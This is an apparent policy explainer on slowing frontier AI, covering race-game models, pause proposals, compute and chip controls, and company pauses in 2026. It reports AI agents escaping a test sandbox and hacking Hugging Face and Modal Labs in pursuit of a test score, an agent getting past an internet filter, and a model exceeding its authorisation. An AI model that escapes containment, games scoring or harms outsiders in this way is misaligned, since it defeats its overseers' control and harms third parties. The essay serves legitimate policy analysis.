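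Some failures also can't be undone. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it can't recall stolen model weights, and it may be unable to shut down agents that have copied themselves onto other people's computers. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, compares recursive self-improvement to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Developers can't use trial and error for such dangers, so they have to do the safety work before they take the step that creates them.

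A slowdown would also give governments more time to respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei illustrates how slowly political institutions act by comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold while a government took a year to respond, but less than threefold if a slowdown stretched the doubling time to eight months. But the government would still have to start work, and a legislature that has ignored the problem for two years could easily keep ignoring it.

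The consent argument for a pause doesn't depend on how the time is used. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, FLI objects that companies are pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without broad public consent. Infobae reports that a safety lead at Anthropic puts the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 percent. Few people have agreed to that risk, and using a chatbot to write emails doesn't count as agreeing to it.

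A critic can reply that elected governments normally consent on behalf of their citizens, and that President Trump has rejected a slowdown. But people in other countries would share the danger, and they have no vote in American elections. The 65,000 signatures also aren't a measure of what the public wants, since people who sign a statement already agree with it.

### The Hugging Face incident

Advocates of slowing down often cite a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they used a previously unknown flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked at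 least one other company, Modal Labs.

OpenAI said the models were intent on solving the test and had concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. To METR, they seemed more interested in how the scoring worked than in stealing answers.

Amodei calls the agents in one incident a "fanatically devoted collective" because some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, though nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that is no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Altman said on a podcast that AI development might have to be paced to give society "enough time" to "harden" itself against new capabilities.

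The incident is good evidence that agents can harm outsiders in pursuit of a test score without anyone asking them to, and that a leading company can fail to contain them. Amodei says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which makes it harder to dismiss this one as a single company's carelessness.

The attack is weaker evidence for a slowdown. The agents were taking a hacking test with their refusals turned down, so we can infer little from their behaviour about how often a model in ordinary use would do the same. Pursuing a high score was also enough to motivate them, without any wish for power. Better isolation might have prevented the attack without slowing research. Amodei's forecast also assumes that alignment stays the same while capability rises, which is the point in dispute. The best reply is that secure test environments take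 time to build, and competing companies will be tempted to run the tests before the environments are ready.

### Delayed benefits, and models to study

Amodei's case against delay is partly personal, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's delay would mean the deaths of people who would otherwise have been cured. It would also postpone higher incomes and cheaper services.

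The loss from a delay depends on which activities stop. Under the 2023 letter, hospitals and drug companies could have kept using every model they already had, and many organisations take years to make full use of a new tool. But Amodei expects the great medical advances to come from models more capable than today's, so continuing to use existing ones reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. The formal models are attempts to work out whether the remaining loss is worth bearing.

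Another objection is that safety researchers need frontier models. Some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable systems, so researchers can't learn to prevent it unless someone trains those systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo thought the 2023 letter premature partly for this reason. Amodei agrees about 2023 but calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, so researchers could keep learning from them for a long time without new ones.

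The problem with his reply is that someone could make the 2023 argument again at any point. In 2028, researchers might see the models of 2026 as the bacteria. That would favour alternating between developing models and studying them, as in Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" or OpenAI's thresholds. Supporters of a complete ban can object that this works only if the first model to show a danger is still weak enough to contain. In the Hugging Face incident, the test environment failed to contain the models.

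### The jump after a pause

During a pause in training, chips and better algorithms could pile up. When the pause ended, developers would use them all at once and capability would jump. This is known as the overhang argument against a pause.

Suppose the compute used in the largest training run has been growing threefold a year, which is within the range CFG assumes, and companies keep buying chips at the same rate through a two-year pause. The first training run afterwards could use nine times as much compute as the last one before it. If better algorithms also tripled what a chip could do each year, the effect would equal an 81-fold increase in compute. Without the pause, developers would have passed through those levels gradually and could have stopped if a model at one of them had behaved badly.

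When a pause ends, developers are no further ahead than they would have been without it. The jump in training compute at that point is dangerous because it comes in one step, but a regulator could spread it out. If the limit on training runs tripled every six months after the pause, compute would return to its old path in two years, with time to test the models at each level. Companies that can't train larger models would also have less reason to buy chips, though they would still want some to run their existing models.

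Algorithmic progress is harder to stop, because researchers can improve algorithms with small experiments that a ban on large training runs would not cover. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) gives a minor example. Smaller-scale research continued inside Anthropic during its delay, and Amodei expects that research to make up some of the lost time. The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a pause that ends abruptly and covers only the largest training runs. It is a weaker objection to a slowdown, because developers keep putting new chips and algorithms to use.

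### Who would gain

Critics in business suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates. After Amodei's second essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that companies able to afford large legal teams would write the rules and shut everyone else out. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also complained that Amodei said nothing about controlling the officials with the kill switch.

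The timing is also a reason for suspicion, because Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days before the essay appeared. The technology editor Reed Albergotti has observed that slowing down suits the laboratories, since each more capable model costs far more than the last and investors can see a path to profit more easily if spending eases. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run, so outsiders can't verify the delay.

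In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Albergotti concluded that the fear is sincere and that people such as Amodei disagree with Sacks about what AI is. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News quotes, argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas AI regulation is argued over loudly in public, where business has less power. That is reassuring about the public argument, but much of a law's effect depends on drafting that few people follow. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked, and one of its main lobbyists then promised changes, including to whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei's November essay says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

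Both supporters and opponents of a slowdown can have commercial interests in the outcome. Amodei and Altman say the industry should slow down. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagrees, and his company would sell fewer chips if it did. Hinton and Bengio signed a much stricter statement than anything Anthropic has proposed. A company's motive is a good reason to demand evidence that outsiders can check, but it doesn't show how dangerous the models are.

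The form of a slowdown also affects whether it would protect the leading companies. A licence that costs millions to obtain hurts small companies most. A cap on the most capable models holds back only the leaders and lets the others catch up, as DeepCent does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves it to a regulator to draw the line. Until a regulator does, start-ups and developers of open models can't know whether the rules would cover them.

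People on both sides of the debate worry about concentrated power. A government that can stop any training run could use that power against its opponents or to favour one company. In the same *AI 2027* ending, a small committee controls the AI. Fast, unrestrained development could also concentrate power if the first company to automate its research left the rest behind. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that Altman warned in August 2026 that AI might end up under the control of a few companies or people. He now supports limits on how capable AI becomes. Fear of concentrated power is therefore not enough by itself to decide whether to slow down, but it does count against any plan that lets one body stop development without courts or legislators to check it.

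### Whether a temporary pause would end

A government that lifts a ban takes the blame if something goes wrong, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if it had lifted the ban sooner. Officials therefore have a reason to keep extending the ban. Under Bostrom's first model, almost any risk is better than never launching, so a pause that became permanent would be a disaster.

The 2023 letter cited human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, as examples of work that society had already paused. Many countries still ban human cloning. But the American government, which stopped funding some gain-of-function research in 2014, resumed in 2017 after replacing the pause with rules for reviewing proposals.

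A pause with an expiry date would not last forever by default, but it might end before researchers had solved any safety problems. Making the end of the pause depend on a condition avoids this only if people can tell when developers have met the condition. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely, but it doesn't specify how much dissent that allows, so a few determined dissenters might keep the ban in place for decades. Supporters can answer that superintelligence should stay banned if nobody can show it to be safe.

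There is no agreed measure of "safe enough". OpenAI proposes to base its thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. In general,

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity also measures capability and not safety. It could tell a regulator when to stop a company and demand evidence, but the evidence would have to come from elsewhere. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests monitorability, roughly whether people can follow what a model is doing.

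In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that safety reports and audits will be effective, since a company that wanted to evade the requirements could. He worries that a bad measure of safety would let dangerous models through, while critics of a pause worry that safe models would be kept out for lack of a good one. Both could happen under the same rule. Regulators can check their imperfect tests of aircraft and medicines against long records of crashes and side effects, but no such record exists for superintelligence.

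### Where people stand

| Position | What stops | What would let it resume | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban until safety is shown | Development of superintelligence | Scientific agreement that it is safe; the 2025 signatories also require public support | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Hinton, Bengio |
| Conditional pause | Progress past a set capability level | Evidence of sufficient safeguards | Altman and Brockman |
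| Pacing by the leading companies | Nothing completely, but each advance takes longer | Does not apply | Amodei, with support from Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind |
| No slowdown | Nothing | Does not apply | Huang, Trump |

MIRI, a Californian research group that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for more than twenty years, holds the most demanding position. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If that claim is right, a slowdown of a few months would only postpone the deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor are nearer the other end of the debate because they prefer resilience to drastic measures.

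The middle positions overlap. Among possible legal limits on frontier AI, Amodei prefers a ban on training or deploying models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards. This would be a conditional pause for any company that lacked the safeguards. He nonetheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be made safe, or why he expects to notice if it can't.

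Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether AI research is about to speed up sharply, whether a year of safety work would remove much of the danger, how many chips would accumulate during a pause, and which companies a law would end up favouring. Evidence could settle these questions, though for some of them it might arrive only after the decision.

Other disagreements would remain even if forecasts were perfect. Two people might both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent and agree that a year's delay would halve it. One could still oppose the delay because sick people would die waiting for treatments, while the other supported it on the grounds that no company should risk the lives of people who haven't agreed. They might also differ over how much power to give a government to prevent a disaster, or over how far AI should ever exceed human intelligence, a question Altman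 and Brockman raise. Whether AI is "safe enough" involves both kinds of dispute, because it depends on the actual chance of disaster and on a value judgment about how much risk to accept.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer the writer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company took part. The answer would help distinguish some of these arguments. People who say no must think that the benefits are worth the risk or that the risk is small, while those who say yes but still oppose a pause are worried about the countries and companies that would not join.

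## Whether rivals would slow down too

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their companies kept releasing more capable models that year. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why companies that would all like to slow down find it so hard.

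### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a simple version of the problem. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

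A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners.

In a race between two teams with μ and e both equal to 1, where neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5 if both choose full safety. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of 0.01, which subtracts 0.005. The net effect is a gain, so the rival cuts its safety too.

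The cuts continue until safety reaches 0.5. Winning is then worth only half as much, so the gain and the loss from another cut would both be 0.005. The chance of disaster is 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25. A team that went back to full safety alone would win only one time in eight, for a payoff of 0.125. Both teams would be better off if both were careful, but neither can bring that about alone.

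With n teams, the safety level in this version is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. The next table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, based on Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
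| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every column. (There is an exception when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.) Reducing enmity between teams helps a lot, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing so by sharing technology or merging projects.

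"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that the risk of disaster rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams, so a leader with a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (1) takes a 70 percent risk. In this model, a narrow lead is dangerous even if the leader would much rather be careful.

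The percentages depend on the invented scale and are not estimates of AI risk. The teams also choose only once, whereas real companies can watch each other and respond.

### What the 2026 models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

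This is one explanation for why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they ask for regulation. A rule that bound every company would relieve each of the pressure to keep up. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI. That position is consistent with both this motive and concern for the public.

A more hopeful result of the model is that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving carefully, its rivals should slow down too. The model doesn't support simply capping everyone's compute, because extra resources can make firms safer when there are few of them. But having few firms also concentrates power, a harm the model doesn't include.

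*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance until they choose to stop for good. Each further step raises a firm's profits and carries some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. If another month of progress would raise profits by 2 percent and the monthly risk of disaster is 1 percent, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. If the risk is 3 percent, it prefers to stop only if its rival also stops. The firms then face a coordination problem and no longer a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on regardless.

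Coordination works if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If firms are slow to learn of a stop, racing forever can be an equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which neither firm gains by changing its own plan, and disaster is then certain. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival would never stop, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. When the firms trust each other moderately, faster detection can do harm, because it tempts each firm to wait until it sees the other stop first.

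In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and danger begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that research. The firms race when risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Suppose that a year of progress at full speed raises both firms' profits by about 20 percent, and that safety research moves half as fast. In the model, the firms are jointly better off slowing to the pace of safety research only if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 10 percent a year. They count only their own lost profits, so they could keep racing even when the risk is far too high for the public. Self-interest is therefore a poor substitute for rules unless the danger is extreme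 and the companies agree that it is.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their internal models can do, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is compatible with the earlier result that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. A team that learns how strong its rival is can see what it would gain by cutting corners. An agreement to slow down depends mostly on teams being able to see that their rivals have stopped, so that they can safely stop too.

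An agreement between rivals could remove some motives for racing more fully than others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates impatience, the harm that each laboratory imposes on others, and the contest to come first. An agreement deals most directly with the contest. An impatient company might still want to go faster than is safe even if it had no rivals.

All of these models assume that firms calculate well, but people under pressure may behave worse. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. A laboratory game is very different from a national security council, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the same reaction among officials, who could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the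 alternative seemed to be lagging behind a rival.

### The lead as a budget

If a front-runner slows down alone, its lead determines how much it can delay before its closest rival catches up. With a six-month lead, it can stop completely for six months or move at half speed for twelve. Either way, it ends up six months behind its original schedule and level with its rival.

The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months. Gan reports that it also estimates the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up would take longer than the lead because the rival would slow down too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from, and worse algorithms and models to steal. The two estimates imply that the rival would move at between a third and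 two thirds of its usual speed.

Other estimates are close to the first figure. Epoch AI, which combines test results into a single index, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but he has an interest in the answer. Index scores cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company that kept its best model in-house would have a longer lead than its scores suggest.

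The catch-up time of about a year is much less certain than the lead, because no country leading in AI has ever stopped developing it. If Chinese companies depend less on American models than the AI Futures Project thinks, the time available for a slowdown is closer to the length of the lead.

How much this budget improves safety depends on how productive safety research is. Gan takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months at full speed. Keeping the risk of catastrophe to about 1 percent a month would take at least 17 months with all compute devoted to safety. A year's delay would stretch the period to 30 months, so the goal might still be within reach if safety research were only 57 percent as productive as assumed. With a six-month delay, it would need to be about 72 percent as productive. These are minimum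 requirements, because the laboratory also needs some of its compute for development.

An illustrative example from the AI Futures Project is less encouraging. It gives a full-speed takeoff a 75 percent chance of ending in an AI takeover, which good regulation reduces to around 40 percent with the United States still ahead of China. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that achieving very low risk would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead would allow without an international agreement.

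A single company has a much smaller lead to give up than a country does. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model is likewise only as careful as its lead allows. By June Anthropic had made a new pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, but the blog Tech Trenches said the company would never have to keep it.

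Companies nonetheless held back several times that year without any agreement. OpenAI paused part of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Axios and OpenAI's own *Path to Astra*. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported a pause. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause followed an incident on the 20th in which an agent got past an internet filter, but the Associated Press linked the pause to agents probing government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

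| Step | What stopped | What continued | How long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for deployment; its largest planned run | The launch of GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | xAI released Grok 4.6; Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | The release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September | Several weeks | OpenAI paused some training, then launched Astra |
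| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Until it was confident of additional safeguards | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI, October | The planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The rollout of the earlier GPT-6 Astra had already begun | No new date given | Google began rolling out Gemini 4 models |
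| Anthropic, November | Pretraining (the first, most expensive stage) of its next model; general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research; sales of existing models | At least six weeks, to January | Google released Gemini 4 Neon |

Google stands out in the last column. Hassabis supports pacing, and in September a Google manager spoke of early signs of recursive self-improvement, yet Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

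Restraint may have affected rivals despite these launches. Companies had trained most of these models before the pauses began, and if a rival slowed its training in response, the effect would appear only months later. Altman did match Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators in September, but that doesn't delay anything. The record is better evidence that companies can voluntarily stop for a few weeks, usually after something has gone wrong.

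It is hard to tell how much ground a company loses to rivals by slowing down. According to the Free Press Journal, Altman said that slowing internal development had been a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced the November delay, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence about the delay's effect. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

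Outsiders can't verify the delay directly. The best evidence for it is Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had put off pretraining for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, though it is scornful of the delay. A rival deciding whether to slow down in return would want more evidence than the filing.

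Amodei also thinks restraint can spread through what he calls a race to the top. Recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. This is plausible for practices that attract staff, such as publishing safety research, but less so for giving up a lead. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set its example, and so encourages others to race as well.

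### The Chinese response

After the November essays, senior Chinese researchers answered Amodei and Altman at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. He wanted regulators to make AI trustworthy rather than curb progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests.

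The two sides were closer than this suggests. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, a concern that overlaps with the American worry about AI that builds its successors. Gong wanted mandatory incident reports and pointed to aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei also uses aviation to argue for compulsory rules. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

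None of the three was announcing government policy. Their suspicion is easy to understand, because Amodei wants China to coordinate on safety while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports, and the AI Futures Project counts slowing China down among the benefits of an American slowdown. An invitation to pace development can look to Beijing like a way to protect America's lead. President Trump had said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

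Some Americans think an agreement is out of reach whatever either side proposes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Lifland would test this by having America pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing. Such a pause would use up part of America's lead before anyone knew whether China would agree, and China might use it to catch up. But America can't learn whether China would return its restraint if it never offers any.

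After the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November, but the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting at that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. By December the status of both arrangements was unclear. Gong suggested that the two sides start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. IFP, an American think tank, wants the two governments to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Neither of these modest proposals requires either country to slow down first.

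### How earlier agreements made compliance visible

An expert interviewed for CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Those treaties, and an earlier pause in biology, depended heavily on how well each party could see what the others were doing.

In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment, and the following year the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. There were no inspectors, but few laboratories could do the work, most relied on public money, and a scientist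 who broke the moratorium would have had to publish the results to get any credit. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from an advance it keeps secret.

Nuclear powers had no such incentive to be open, but other countries could detect their tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within two months had set off the largest bomb ever exploded. Everyone could see that the moratorium was over, but by then the Soviet Union had already prepared a large series of tests. AI developers could likewise stockpile chips and algorithms during a pause.

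The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the parties could not agree on the inspections needed to tell small ones from earthquakes.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme in breach of it. Countries have still seldom used such weapons. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes one proposed explanation, that these weapons are quite likely to infect the user. A shared danger can therefore restrain use without verification, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's models when risk is high. But it did not stop the Soviet Union from developing the weapons, and a pause on AI would have to stop development as well as use.

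AI training falls somewhere between these cases. The largest runs need data centres that are hard to hide, though an outsider can't easily tell what the chips inside are doing. Small experiments on algorithms are about as easy to conceal as work on germs. The negotiators of the 1963 treaty banned only the tests they could detect and left the rest for later. Governments could do the same with AI by starting with the largest training runs, but the underground tests that the treaty allowed went on for decades.

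## Designing a slowdown

A government that wants to slow AI down has to restrict something its inspectors can check. Chips are easy to count, but the count shows little about how dangerous their owner's models are. The chance that people lose control of a model is much closer to what matters, but nobody can measure it. The 2026 proposals would restrict chips and how companies use them, the models that do AI research, the capabilities of new models, or the estimated risk of losing control.

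### Rules about compute

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published four options for an American slowdown. The first, and the easiest to enforce, is a temporary pause during which companies must use all their compute to run finished models for outside customers (inference). Auditors would have to confirm that no chips were training or improving a model. Companies might generate training data in advance, and their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, but nobody could train a new frontier model. The group sees this as a stopgap until the government has a rule that lets training resume.

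The second option sets minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors can check whether chips are serving customers, but a customer could use them to generate training data and send it back to the AI company. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

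Safety research is harder to check, because much research improves both safety and capability and the company knows far more about it than the auditor does. The proposal would make companies publish the code and results from the share of compute set aside for safety research, with a few approved exceptions. A company that used that compute to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But researchers might avoid working with the company's secret production code, which would make their findings less useful. The group would start with a share of about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules worked.

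A more drastic proposal would build the restriction into the chips. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on pausing frontier training for about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with the magazine Nautilus. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which restrict some of the operations needed for training. They could also set the chips to run only models that had passed safety standards.

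A few governments could control the supply of new chips, because one Dutch company makes all of the most advanced machines for printing them and one German company makes the mirrors for those machines. Governments would also have to register the existing chips, using sales and tax records, and check that nobody was training on them. Fithian thinks large-scale cheating would be difficult, since training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Someone with 5,000 hidden chips would need 20 times as long, or roughly seven to ten years.

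But that calculation assumes algorithms stay the same. If algorithms improved enough each year to triple what a chip could do, the same training run would need about 11,000 chips after two years and about 400 after five, and 400 chips are easy to hide. A ten-year pause would therefore have to slow research on algorithms too. The scheme would help by leaving researchers fewer chips to experiment on, but that might not be enough.

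The chips would also let people run more and more copies of existing models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not during training, so a ban on training would not rule out similar attacks.

### Rules about using AI to build AI

The AI Futures Project's third option is a lag before companies can use new models for AI research. For example, a company might have to wait at least nine months after a model finished training. Customers would probably get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would give outsiders time to find problems. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. To enforce the lag, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether that counted as AI research.

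A lag slows research most when progress is fast. Gan models a lab whose research speeds up as its models improve. By the paper's formula, a three-month lag would slow research by about 9 percent soon after AI automates coding. Eighteen months in, when each model is far better than the one from three months before, the same lag would slow research by more than two thirds. The AI Futures Project suggests that people who doubt AI will improve itself rapidly could accept the rule, because they would expect it to make little difference.

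Dario Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement would impose a shorter lag. Diario TI reports that a much more capable model could not be used to help develop the next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and that an agency could extend the wait. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he compares this to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day wait.

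In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait for each model generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, which is about as much as America's lead is thought to allow. The real delays would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

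The speed limit is one of five principles that Amodei wants in a federal law. Three of the others would give regulators information and the power to act on it:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they started training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release.
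- Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks.

These powers would cover a model like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which its developer uses only internally. They would not slow anyone down unless a regulator used them.

### Rules about capability and risk

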